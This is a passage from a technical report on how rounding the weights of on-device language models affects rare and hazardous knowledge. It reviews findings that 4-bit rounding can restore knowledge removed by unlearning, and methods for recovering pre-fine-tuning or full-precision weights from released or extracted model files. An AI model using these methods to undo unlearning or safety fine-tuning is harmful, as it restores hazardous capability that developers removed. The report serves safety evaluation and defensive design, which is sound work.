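These methods could harm rare facts more than the average number of bits suggests. A group of weights that stores mostly obscure facts has little effect on average accuracy or on the model's output for ordinary calibration text, so a developer's test would rank it among the safest to round. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

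### Adapters that win back accuracy

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains after fixing the main ones. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Let Ŵ be a rounded weight matrix and x the signals that reach it. Without an adapter the layer computes Ŵx. With one, it computes

(Ŵ + AB)x

where A is a tall, narrow matrix and B a short, wide one. If Ŵ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 has 2,000 × 16 weights in A and 16 × 2,000 in B, or 64,000 in total, which is 1.6% as many. Stored at 16 bits each, they add about 0.26 bits per weight to the model.

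Apple trained adapters of this size over the rounded 2024 model, which it kept frozen. Teams building features such as summaries then trained these recovery adapters further for their own tasks. Apple said the recovery adapters brought the 3.7-bit model to the same accuracy as the uncompressed one. For the 2025 model, Apple trained the recovery adapters on the same mixture of data as the original model.

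Apple used adapters differently in its 2025 server model, which is too big for a phone. Before rounding, it split each adapted weight matrix into its few strongest patterns and a remainder. It moved the patterns into the adapter, where they kept their precision, and rounded only the remainder. This reduces the error because the remainder contains smaller numbers.

An adapter can't reverse every rounding error, because it has only 64,000 numbers to correct 4 million separate errors. It can correct the patterns of error that do the most harm on its training text, but a fact that rarely appears in that text has little influence on which patterns it corrects. Adapters therefore probably restore common abilities better than rare facts, though Apple's published scores aren't enough to test this.

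The adapters also ship with the model. Simon found that Core Advanced loads a small adapter for each use, and the one that ordinary apps call has 28.7 MiB of weights. Someone who copied the model off a device would probably copy its adapters too, so a fair comparison with full precision would keep them attached to the rounded model.

### What Apple measured

Apple's 2025 report gives scores for its phone and server models at 16 bits and after all compression steps, including the adapters. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

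| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, original | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| Phone, compressed | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
| Server, original | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server, compressed | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

The phone model lost 3.4 points on MMLU. Corrected for guessing, its score fell from 57% to 53%, a relative loss of about 8%. It lost about 3% on IFEval. The server model lost only about 1.5% of its corrected MMLU score, and its instruction following improved slightly.

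When Apple compared its phone model with other developers' models on MMLU, it used the score of the 16-bit version. That version scored 67.85, above the 66.37 of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights. The compressed version scored 64.4, which is below Qwen but above Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights (62.81).

None of these scores measures factual recall, since the only knowledge test, MMLU, is multiple-choice. Apple also asked people to compare the models' answers to several kinds of prompt, including "open question answering", but it published only overall preferences. Graders also judged the truthfulness of the 2026 models, but a model can be truthful without recalling facts, either by saying it doesn't know or by accurately summarizing a document the user supplied. Other developers don't seem to have published recall scores for their phone models before and after quantization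 either.

Apple's 2025 report says the phone model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge", so Apple has little reason to measure how well the model recalls facts. The model mainly handles tasks such as summarizing and rewriting text, where the facts are already in the prompt. If rounding removed a large share of the model's obscure facts, most of these features would work as before and Apple might not notice.

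In the biography experiments with a short cooldown, 3-bit models kept about half of their capacity and ternary models about a quarter, so a 2-bit model might fall between the two. An 8% loss on MMLU is consistent with a much larger loss of rare facts but doesn't demonstrate one.

Reasoning may have suffered too. Apple's developer guide lists basic maths, code and logical reasoning as uses to avoid, and Simon found that Core Advanced came last of four models in maths. Neither fact shows what effect rounding had, since nobody outside Apple can test the full-precision version. But they do suggest that a phone model that has lost its rare facts would not necessarily still reason well.

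### Gemini Nano and other models

Google's counterpart to Apple's model is Gemini Nano, which Android makes available to apps. The review *On-Device Language Models* (2024) reports that Google trained the first version to imitate larger Gemini models and then rounded its weights to 4 bits. By April 2026, Nano was available on over 140 million devices, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026).

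The next version, Gemini Nano 4, is a different model, so the 4-bit figure can't be assumed to apply to it. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, write that Nano 4 is based on Google's open Gemma 4 models and would reach phones later in the year. *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (Android Authority, 2026) links it to the two smallest, E2B and E4B, where E stands for "effective" and the numbers are roughly how many billions of weights are in active use. Google says that Nano 4 is up to four times faster than the previous version and uses up to 60% less battery, but a change in architecture can have the same effects, so these figures don't establish its precision.

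Meta released Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion weights, for phones and other small devices. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Meta offered two kinds of rounded version. One used QAT with LoRA adapters, much like Apple's 2025 model. The other used SpinQuant, a post-training quantization (PTQ) method that rotates the weights to remove outliers. For example, rotating the pair 4.7 and 0.1 by 45 degrees gives about 3.4 and 3.3, and because the largest weight is now smaller, the scale can be finer. The model applies the opposite rotation to the signals, so only the rounding error changes the result. A rotation across many more weights can spread one outlier much more thinly.

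The same survey puts Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, in the same niche, and reports that by 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion weights at 4 bits. The models that come installed on those phones may differ.

Users and app developers can choose other precisions. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 4 billion weights at 2, 4 and 6 bits, which it treated as the practical range for phones. It rounded these open models after training, so they resemble the models in most recall experiments more than Apple's do. A 2-bit version of one of these models and Apple's 2-bit model probably retain very different amounts of factual knowledge.

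### Why results from server models may not carry over

Much of the evidence on PTQ comes from models with 7 billion weights or more. Phone models are usually smaller, and the same rounding tends to degrade smaller models more. Zhou and colleagues' formula implies this for recall.

Phone models also tend to be trained on far more text per weight. Kumar and colleagues found that this makes later rounding more harmful. Apple trained its 2025 phone model on about 14 trillion tokens, or roughly 4,700 per weight, more than twice the ratio for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Phi-3-mini, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, had a lower ratio of about 870.

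Training a model for low precision can greatly reduce the loss. Even with optimized scales, rounding a finished 3-billion-weight Llama model to 2 bits lowered its benchmark score by almost 18 points. Apple's model of about the same size, which was trained for low precision, lost 3.4 points on MMLU at the same nominal precision. The models and test conditions differ, but probably not enough to explain a fivefold difference in the loss. Using 2 bits did not destroy the knowledge of Apple's phone model, at least the kind MMLU tests.

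Apple's server model lost much less than its phone model, but this difference doesn't show the effect of size alone. Besides being larger, the server model had 3.6 bits per weight instead of 2 and went through PTQ rather than QAT.

The figure of 3.6 bits is also slightly too low. Apple packed each block of 36 server weights into 128 bits, or 3.56 bits per weight, but also stored a 16-bit number for each block, which brings the total to 4.0 bits per weight. The difference matters when someone reads a "3.6-bit" result as evidence about what happens below 4 bits.

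### Copies from devices and open alternatives

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's devices and system software. Most were small models for tasks such as filtering spam, and 368 had readable, unencrypted weights. The collection doesn't show whether outsiders could also obtain readable weights for Apple's language model.

For many language models that run on phones, copying the weights off a device would be pointless because the developers have already published them. Anyone can download Llama 3.2, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3 and Gemma, usually at full precision, whereas the phone holds a rounded copy.

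Gemini Nano 4 is a closed model, but Google has published the weights of a related model, Gemma 4. These weights differ from Nano's because Google adapted the model further for Android, but they probably contain much of the same knowledge without the loss from rounding. Someone looking for obscure facts would do better to start with Gemma. Gemma's weights might also help someone repair a copied model.

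Apple hasn't published the weights of its on-device models, so the safeguard argument applies most directly to them. But a copy of the 2025 model would be less capable than some models that are free to download. In Apple's comparison, the open Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights scored 75.1 on MMLU, while Apple's compressed model scored 64.4. Core Advanced might be a more valuable target because it has nearly seven times as many weights, but Apple hasn't published an MMLU score for it at any precision.

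## What rounding leaves of hazardous knowledge

Apple's 2025 phone model kept most of its MMLU score at 2 bits, but MMLU covers ordinary academic subjects. The safeguard argument's second premise is that hazardous information consists of rare facts. If much of it is common knowledge, rounding will leave that part in place even if a phone model loses many rare facts.

### Textbook science, specialist detail and practical know-how

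Textbook science is what a university course in biology, chemistry or computing teaches. Someone planning harm would need some of it, but so would a nurse or a programmer. It appears in thousands of documents, so a model probably gives correct answers much higher scores than wrong ones, and 4-bit rounding should barely affect this knowledge.

Specialist detail appears in print in only a few places, such as one research paper or an old technical manual. A phone model probably never learned most of it. A model with 3 billion weights can answer few of Li's questions beyond the second of seven tiers of obscurity, even at full precision. Any specialist detail the model did learn should be the first knowledge to disappear at 3 bits or below, because it fits the definition of a long-tail fact.

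Badhe and colleagues count practical know-how as long-tail knowledge. People learn it by doing a job and seldom write it down, so training text contains little of it and rounding has little to remove from the model.

The premise therefore fits specialist detail much better than the other two. It also matters which of the three people lack. If most would-be attackers fail because they lack practical know-how, losing some specialist detail makes a model hardly any safer, since it couldn't have supplied that know-how anyway.

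This division fits cybersecurity less well than biology. Much of a model's danger in cybersecurity comes from its skill in reading and writing code, which is closer to reasoning than to recall. Rounding can reduce that skill too, but then the model also gets worse at ordinary programming.

### Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 3,260 of these questions, covering biosecurity and cybersecurity. They rounded the finished model with GPTQ and AWQ. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would average 25%.

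| Bits | WMDP, GPTQ | MMLU, GPTQ | WMDP, AWQ | MMLU, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 58 | 62 | 58 | 62 |
| 8 | 58 | 62 | 58 | 62 |
| 4 | 56 | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 46 | 52 | 53 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 27 |

At 4 bits the model lost 1 or 2 points on WMDP, or 3–6% of its score after correction for guessing. At 3 bits it lost 39% of its corrected WMDP score with GPTQ and 18% with AWQ, compared with 43% and 24% of its corrected MMLU score. If the hazardous facts in WMDP were much rarer than the facts in MMLU, the WMDP score should have fallen faster, but it fell at about the same rate or slightly more slowly.

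WMDP may contain few rare facts. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes a way to remove hazardous knowledge from models, reports that Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scored 74.2% on WMDP's biology questions and 73.0% on MMLU. Models of that size miss most long-tail facts, so the biology score would be surprising if the questions mostly tested such facts. Having answer options to choose from raises the score, but it does so on MMLU too. WMDP therefore probably measures textbook science better than specialist detail, and none of these results shows how fast rounding removes hazardous specialist detail.

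Rounding also removes hazardous knowledge less selectively than methods designed for that purpose. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied one such method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disturbs the signals inside the model when the input concerns a chosen topic. At 16 bits, RMU lowered the WMDP score from 58 to 29 but the MMLU score only from 62 to 57. After correction for guessing, it removed about 88% of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP detects and 14% of the general knowledge. Using 3-bit GPTQ instead would remove more general knowledge than hazardous knowledge.

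No WMDP scores appear to have been published for a phone-sized model at 2 to 4 bits. Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran experiments on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but these tested pruning and fact editing, and MMLU was their only measure of knowledge. There also seem to be no WMDP results for models that had quantization-aware training, so the collapse to chance at 2 bits is a poor guide to Apple's 2025 model, which was trained that way.

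The closest evidence from phones concerns harmless questions. *PalmBench* (2024), a study of compressed models on mobile platforms, compared rounded models' answers with the unrounded original's on two sets of general questions. The 4-bit versions mostly matched the original, but the 3-bit versions were not much better than the 2-bit ones, which suggests a sharp drop between 4 and 3 bits.

### Why a multiple-choice score can stay up while recall falls

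In free recall, the right answer has to be more probable than anything else the model might write, not just the three alternatives in a multiple-choice test. Suppose someone asks which river a small town stands on. The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | Original | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Right river | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A wrong river that is not among the options | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Best wrong option in the test | 0.06 | 0.08 |

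When asked an open question, the rounded model now names the wrong river, but on the multiple-choice test it still picks the right one by a factor of three. The test would detect the loss only if the options included the wrong river that this model names.

Results from models that write their own answers fit this. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, rounding Llama 2 70B Chat kept its MMLU score within 1% of the original, but the 4-bit version made more mistakes in written answers, rambled and often ignored instructions. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) had models write short biographies and checked the facts in them. Accuracy stayed within a point of the original at 8 bits but dropped at 4 bits.

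A low score can also mislead. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a model scored 56.2% on MMLU at 4 bits and 57.5% at 8, and most of the accuracy it lost at 2 bits came from replies that were not valid answers. A 2-bit model might fail a hazard test because it can no longer reply in the required format, even if its weights still hold some of the facts.

Free recall matters more than multiple-choice accuracy for judging a copied phone model, because someone seeking dangerous information has no list of answers to choose from. So the 3–6% loss at 4 bits is probably an underestimate of what Llama 3 lost.

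### Unlearning that fails at 4 bits

In the cases so far, rounding has either removed hazardous knowledge or left it alone, but it can also bring knowledge back. Developers who want a model to forget a body of text can retrain it from scratch without that text, but this takes a lot of compute. Unlearning takes less because it uses only a short round of extra training to make the model fail on the text it should forget, while a second collection of text, the retain set, helps the model keep everything else.

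Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded models that had gone through unlearning and found that much of the forgotten material returned. Their main experiments used MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text:

- NEWS consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, which the MUSE researchers taught to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.
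- BOOKS consists of the *Harry Potter* novels, which they taught to another model of the same size that had never seen them. Pages from a fan wiki serve as the retain set.

The researchers also trained comparison models on only the retain sets, to show how a model would score if it had never seen the forgotten text.

Zhang and colleagues used four of the measures in MUSE. The recitation measure gives the model the opening of a passage and scores the overlap between its continuation and the real text. The knowledge measure tests how well the model answers questions about the text in its own words. The privacy measure tests whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data. The last measure repeats the question test on the retain set to check that the model kept what it should.

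Zhang and colleagues tried two basic unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so that the model gets worse at predicting the text to be forgotten. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as an example of a bad answer. They ran each method alone and with one of two protections for other knowledge, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty on KL divergence from the original model on that set. The table shows recitation of the novels and answers to questions about the news. Lower scores mean better forgetting.

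| Model | BOOKS recitation, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | NEWS questions, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
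| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |
| Never saw the text | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |

At 8 bits the unlearned models behaved much as they did at full precision. At 4 bits, all four came within 5 points of the rounded original on the news questions, and three of the four could again recite most of what the rounded original could. Their scores on the retain set generally recovered too. With gradient ascent and the KL penalty, for example, the NEWS retain score rose from 23.1 to 45.8, so rounding undid the side effects of unlearning as well as the forgetting. The two methods without protection gave a different result. Gradient ascent alone scored zero at every precision because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the retain set.

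Zhang and colleagues report that, with the protected methods, models at full precision kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, and models at 4 bits kept 83%. In their example of gradient ascent with the KL penalty on BOOKS, the share rises from 13% to 89%, but the 13% is relative to the full-precision original's recitation score and the 89% is relative to the 4-bit original's lower score. Measured against the full-precision original throughout, the rise is from 13% to 76%, which is still very large. The averages probably mix baselines in the same way.

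Several rounding methods bring back some of the knowledge that unlearning suppressed. Zhang and colleagues used plain rounding for the table, and GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results on NEWS. Rounding had a similar effect outside MUSE, on RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. Gradient ascent lowered a model's score on RWKU questions from 76.4 to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3. Training the model to say that it didn't know lowered the score to 25.7, and rounding raised it to 47.3.

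The top row of the table also gives a rare measurement of free recall at 4 bits. Without unlearning, rounding lowered the score on news questions from 63.9 to 54.4, and on questions about the novels from 59.4 to 36.8. Even a model that never saw the text gets some points for overlapping words, so the share of knowledge lost was larger than the share of points lost. However, the models had learned these texts through brief extra training, which may have left them more weakly stored than knowledge from the original training.

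### One weight before and after rounding

Suppose a weight is 0.52 in the original model and unlearning moves it to 0.54. If the 4-bit rounding step is 0.1, both values round to 0.5, which erases the edit. If the same thing happens to most weights, the rounded unlearned model is almost identical to the rounded original, which still contains the text that unlearning was meant to remove.

Rounding to 8 bits uses a step 16 times smaller, here 0.00625. The original weight becomes 0.519 and the unlearned one 0.538, so most of the edit survives. Unlearning edits are small by design. The training steps are typically far smaller than in ordinary training, and the protection for the retain set keeps the weights close to their original values.

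An edit can survive rounding even if it moves a weight by less than a whole step, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues write. With a step of 0.1, an edit of 0.02 that moves a weight from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses the boundary at 0.55, so the rounded weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an edit of that size crosses one about a fifth of the time. Rounding erases most of the unlearning edits and leaves the rest as scattered, oversized changes, which may be why some recoveries were only partial.

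If a phone maker trains a model to unlearn hazardous knowledge at full precision and then rounds the model to 4 bits, the version on the phone would have different weights from the one that passed the safety test, and could contain more of that knowledge. If the unlearned model is public, anyone can round it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls rounding one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, since it needs no special prompts or further training.

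### Unlearning methods built to survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy, SURE, which makes larger edits to fewer weights by using ten times the learning rate of the methods above and changing only the 1–10% of the model's components that mattered most to the text being forgotten. For gradient ascent with the KL penalty on BOOKS, SURE cut the 4-bit recitation score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the retain score fell from 51.3 to 35.5.

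SURE helped less with questions, which are closer to what an attacker would ask. With NPO and the KL penalty, the 4-bit model scored 34.2 on questions about the novels without SURE and 36.9 with it, about the same as the rounded original. The model had stopped reciting the books but could still answer questions about them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SURE is also very sensitive to its settings.

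*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates larger edits in selected layers, and it counts how many of the edited weights have moved by at least half a rounding step. A weight that moves exactly half a step has an even chance of crossing a boundary, so the count helps predict whether the edits survive rounding but doesn't guarantee it. The paper is unusual in using a phone-sized model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weight settings whose close neighbours also fail on the forgotten text, so that a small rounding error doesn't undo the forgetting. It reports that its 4-bit models stayed close to their full-precision versions.

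*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses an adapter for unlearning. If a phone stored such an adapter separately and at higher precision, rounding the main weights would not erase the edit. But someone who had copied the files could leave out the adapter and have the model as it was before unlearning. The edit therefore protects extracted weights only if the developer merges it into the main weights before rounding and it survives the rounding.

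With some of these methods, a little knowledge still returns after rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale* reports that rounding its unlearned NEWS model to 4 bits raised the recitation score from 1.1 to 5.8 and the question score from 19.4 to 28.8. Both scores stayed below those of a model that had never seen the articles (20.1 and 35.4 at 4 bits), so the unlearning still counts as successful.

*KUDA*, which changes how a few layers represent the unwanted topic, gives the most direct results on hazardous knowledge. The first column of the table shows WMDP biology and MMLU scores for the original model at full precision, and the other columns show them for the unlearned model.

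| Model and test | Original | Unlearned, BF16 | Unlearned, 8 bits | Unlearned, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, biology | 63.8 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.3 |
| Zephyr 7B, MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 59.6 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.3 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, biology | 74.2 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 73.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 |

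The biology and cybersecurity scores stayed near chance after rounding. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had already found that Llama 3 with RMU also scored low on WMDP after 4-bit rounding, at about 27%. The failure that Zhang and colleagues found in news, novels and biographies has therefore not appeared in the tests of hazardous knowledge.

It is not clear why. Zhang and colleagues say that Kolbeinsson and colleagues overlooked whether the unlearned model stayed useful, and a method that damages a model heavily will make edits large enough to survive rounding. But RMU lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by only 5 points. When Zhang and colleagues tried RMU on the novels, it broke the model at full precision, and the model scored 0 on questions about both the novels and the retain set. Rounding then raised the two scores to 29.3 and 41.8. RMU thus behaved very differently on the two tasks, perhaps because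 of its settings.

The form of the test may also explain part of the difference. WMDP is multiple-choice, so its scores could miss knowledge that a model would reveal in open answers. KUDA's forgetting held up on the open questions of MUSE, so such missed knowledge is less likely with KUDA than with RMU. Nobody seems to have tested whether unlearned hazardous knowledge returns in open answers at 4 bits, or in a phone-sized model.

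### What goes, what stays and what can return

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits plausibly removes a little specialist detail and almost no textbook science. Rounding to 3 bits removes some of both, and a model with 8 billion weights lost general knowledge at least as fast as the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark. The claim about specialist detail is based on harmless obscure questions, because no hazard test separates rare facts from common ones. Practical know-how changes little because the model had little of it before rounding.

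Rounding can bring back knowledge that a developer removed with small edits, but only if the original model would still have known it after rounding. Textbook science is therefore the most likely to return, along with any specialist detail that the model had learned firmly. A rare fact might stay lost if the model had scored it only slightly above the alternatives, because either unlearning or rounding noise could have removed it.

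The order of the steps therefore matters. A developer who unlearns first and rounds afterwards should repeat the hazard tests on the rounded model, using both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. If the model then goes through quantization-aware training, it needs another test, because that training changes the weights again and could either preserve or undo the unlearning.

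## Whether the original weights can be recovered from the rounded ones

Someone who copies a rounded model off a phone may try to turn it back into the full-precision model. "Restoring full precision" can mean three different things:

- converting the file, so that it stores the rounded values in a 16-bit format
- recovering the values that the weights had before rounding
- recovering the behaviour, so that the model answers as the original did, whatever its weights are

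A program can easily convert the file to FP16 by multiplying each code by its scale, but this does not recover the original weights. At 4 bits, the example group −0.30, 0.02, 0.11, 0.47 became −0.27, 0, 0.13, 0.47, and the converted file contains those rounded numbers. It is about four times as large but holds no additional information, so the weight that was 0.02 is still zero. *Neural Network Quantization for Efficient Inference* (2021) explains that multiplying by the scale can't undo the error introduced by rounding. People convert files mainly because a lot of software for further training expects 16-bit weights.

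The original weights generally can't be recovered exactly from the rounded file alone, because rounding maps many different values to the same one. Recovering the model's behaviour doesn't require the original weights, since models with different weights can give the same answers. Further training can restore some of that behaviour, but only by adding information from outside the file.

### Many originals for each code

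A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible patterns and a 4-bit code has 16, so on average 65,536 / 16 = 4,096 patterns share each code. For a group of four weights, an average of 4,096⁴, or about 280 trillion, different sets of original values share the same four codes.

The number of FP16 patterns per code varies widely around the average, because FP16 values are packed much more densely near zero. In the example group, code 0 covers about 20,600 FP16 patterns, for weights between about −0.034 and 0.034, while code 4 covers only about 340, for weights between 0.235 and 0.302. Most of the patterns that share code 0 differ very slightly, as 0.00001 and 0.00002 do, and these differences would hardly affect the model's answers. Counting patterns therefore exaggerates how much useful detail rounding discards.

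### The data-processing inequality

A cleverer program can't get around this limit. Let W be the original weights, Q the rounded ones, and R anything that a program computes from Q alone:

W → Q → R

The data-processing inequality states that

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; Q)

where I(W; Q) is the mutual information between W and Q, the number of bits by which knowing Q reduces uncertainty about W. In words, nothing computed from the rounded weights alone can reveal more about the originals than the rounded weights already do. If all 65,536 patterns were equally likely, a weight would contain 16 bits of information, and its 4-bit code would reveal 4 of them. The other 12 would stay unknown however long the program ran.

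In the example group, 0.11 and 0.15 both become code 2, and the phone restores both as 0.13. If originals near 0.11 are more common, a program could restore code 2 as 0.12 instead and be closer on average, but it still couldn't tell which weights had been 0.11 and which 0.15.

The same reasoning applies to facts. If F is the set of facts in the training text, the chain becomes F → W → Q → R, and R can't contain more information about F than Q does. If rounding has completely removed a minor official's birthday from the weights, no program can recover it from the phone's copy of the model.

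The inequality holds only if R depends on W solely through Q. Using a second rounding of the same model, a closely related model or some of the training text to compute R would break that condition.

### How much of the discarded detail carried facts

Rounding a 16-bit weight to 4 bits discards 12 bits, most of which probably never stored any facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, a 16-bit weight stored about 2 bits of fact, and rounding to 8 bits did not lower that figure. Rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered it by 1.3 bits, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured a fall of about 1.6 bits. The lost capacity was therefore only 11–13% of the bits discarded, so an attacker would need to recover far less than every discarded digit.

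Some of those 1.3 to 1.6 bits may also remain in the rounded weights, because knowledge capacity measures only what a model can produce. Suppose the original model gave a person's correct birth city, one of 200 possible cities, a probability of 1, and the rounded model gives that city and one wrong city a probability of 1/2 each. The model has lost only 1 of the fact's 7.6 bits, and someone could recover the fact by checking the two cities against a public record. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the record is outside information.

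A 4-bit weight can hold 2 bits of factual information, so counting bits can't prove that 4-bit rounding destroys any. A ternary model with a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights can hold at most 1.58 + 0.25 = 1.83 bits per weight. If the original stored 2 bits of factual information per weight, ternary rounding must destroy at least 0.17 of them, or about 8%. Real models probably store much less than 2 bits per weight, so counting bits doesn't prove that ternary rounding destroys any of their factual information either. The measured losses come from how rounding scrambles the weights, and they don't show how much information a better way of reading the rounded weights could recover.

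A researcher could test this by rounding a trained biography model, training a small program to read the facts about half of the people from the model's signals, and then testing the program on the other half. If the program named more birth cities correctly than the rounded model did, those facts would still be in the weights. If it did no better, rounding would probably have erased them, although a better program might still find some.

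### Two roundings of one model

If a developer rounds the same original weights separately into two files, an attacker with both files has two ranges for each weight, and the original value must lie in both ranges. The table shows these ranges for the example group at 5 bits, where the scale is 0.47/15, and at 4 bits, where it is 0.47/7.

| Original | Range from 5 bits | Range from 4 bits | Overlap |
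|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.329 to −0.298 | −0.302 to −0.235 | −0.302 to −0.298 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 to 0.047 | −0.034 to 0.034 | 0.016 to 0.034 |
| 0.11 | 0.110 to 0.141 | 0.101 to 0.168 | 0.110 to 0.141 |

The two files together determine the first weight seven times more precisely than the 5-bit file alone. They narrow the range for the second weight by 43% and don't narrow it for the third. The largest weight, 0.47, can be recovered without a second file because it sets the scale.

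The files help only if the developer made both from the original weights. If someone made the 4-bit file by rounding the 5-bit one, it adds no information about the originals. The ranges are also reliable only if the developer rounded each weight to the nearest allowed value. GPTQ doesn't always do this, so the true weight can lie outside the range.

A phone maker could create this situation by shipping the same model at different precisions on different devices. Apple's two 2026 models are not an example, because they have different numbers of weights.

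### Guessing from regularities in the weights

Rounding each weight separately hides any relationship between neighbouring weights, but a program may still be able to infer it from the codes of a whole patch. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits what can be learned from the whole file, not from each code on its own.

In *ReRound*, Hsieh and Kung (2026) trained a program to guess the original weights from the rounded ones. They started with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, and trained it on 64 × 64 patches of weights instead of pictures. It learned to produce the full-precision version of each patch from the 2-bit version. Training took about two to three and a half hours on two consumer graphics cards, and reconstructing a whole small model took four to ten hours on one.

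The researchers wanted to round models better, not to undo rounding. When a weight falls almost exactly halfway between two allowed values, they use the reconstruction to help decide which way to round it. To test whether the reconstruction helped, they compared it with changing the same number of weights at random. The table shows the average score on four tests of common sense and reading for OLMo 2, a model with about 1 billion weights.

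| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 58.1 | 54.3 |
| Random changes | 58.5 | 54.1 |
| Changes guided by the reconstruction | 59.4 | 55.1 |

The guided changes scored about a point higher than the random ones at both precisions, so the reconstruction seems to pick up some real regularity. But the gain is small, the method changes at most 1% of the weights in each matrix, and none of the four tests measures recall of rare facts. The scores also don't measure how close the reconstructed weights are to the originals. Hsieh and Kung note that different original patches can round to the same 2-bit patch, and they don't treat the output as an exact recovery.

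An attacker with only a phone's files couldn't repeat the experiment, because Hsieh and Kung trained the program on the original weights of the model it was reconstructing. The program therefore contained information about W that hadn't passed through Q. A more realistic attack would be to train the program on an open model and apply it to a closed one, which might work if the two are close relatives, as Gemma 4 and Gemini Nano 4 seem to be. Hsieh and Kung list this kind of transfer between models as future work.

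Other evidence suggests that rounding errors have some structure. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) used adapters to repair a model with some 2-bit layers and needed as few as 10,000 artificial training samples. An earlier study needed 90,000 to 120,000 to repair weights that researchers had deliberately disturbed. The difference may mean that rounding errors are more regular and easier to correct than deliberate disturbances, but the experiments also used different models and put the adapters in different layers.

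### Recovering weights from several fine-tuned versions

One kind of weight recovery works almost perfectly. Developers often give a model extra training, called fine-tuning, before releasing it, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests. If they do this with a LoRA adapter and then merge the adapter into the original weights, the released file contains only the sum of the two. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that the original weights can be recovered from several such releases of the same model.

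Their method starts by averaging the fine-tuned versions to get a first guess at the original. It then

1. subtracts the guess from each version,
2. keeps only the few strongest patterns in each difference, since a small adapter can't have contributed more than that,
3. subtracts those patterns from each version and averages the results to get a better guess,

and repeats these steps until the guess stops changing. It needs no training text and never runs the model. Horwitz and colleagues recovered the weights of Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. With eight versions that had undergone alignment training, the typical error fell from about 10⁻⁵ for a single fine-tuned version to about 10⁻¹¹. For comparison, 4-bit rounding moved the weights in the example group by up to 0.03.

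The method works because an adapter's change to a matrix can be described with relatively few numbers. A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns has 4 million unknown original weights. Each fine-tuned version with a rank-16 adapter adds 64,000 unknowns but supplies 4 million known sums, so the known numbers soon far outnumber the unknown ones as versions accumulate.

Rounding changes every weight by a different amount, so there is no small set of patterns to find and subtract. The attacker normally has one rounded copy, with one coarse code for each unknown weight. The success of Horwitz and colleagues therefore gives no reason to expect that anyone could undo rounding the same way.

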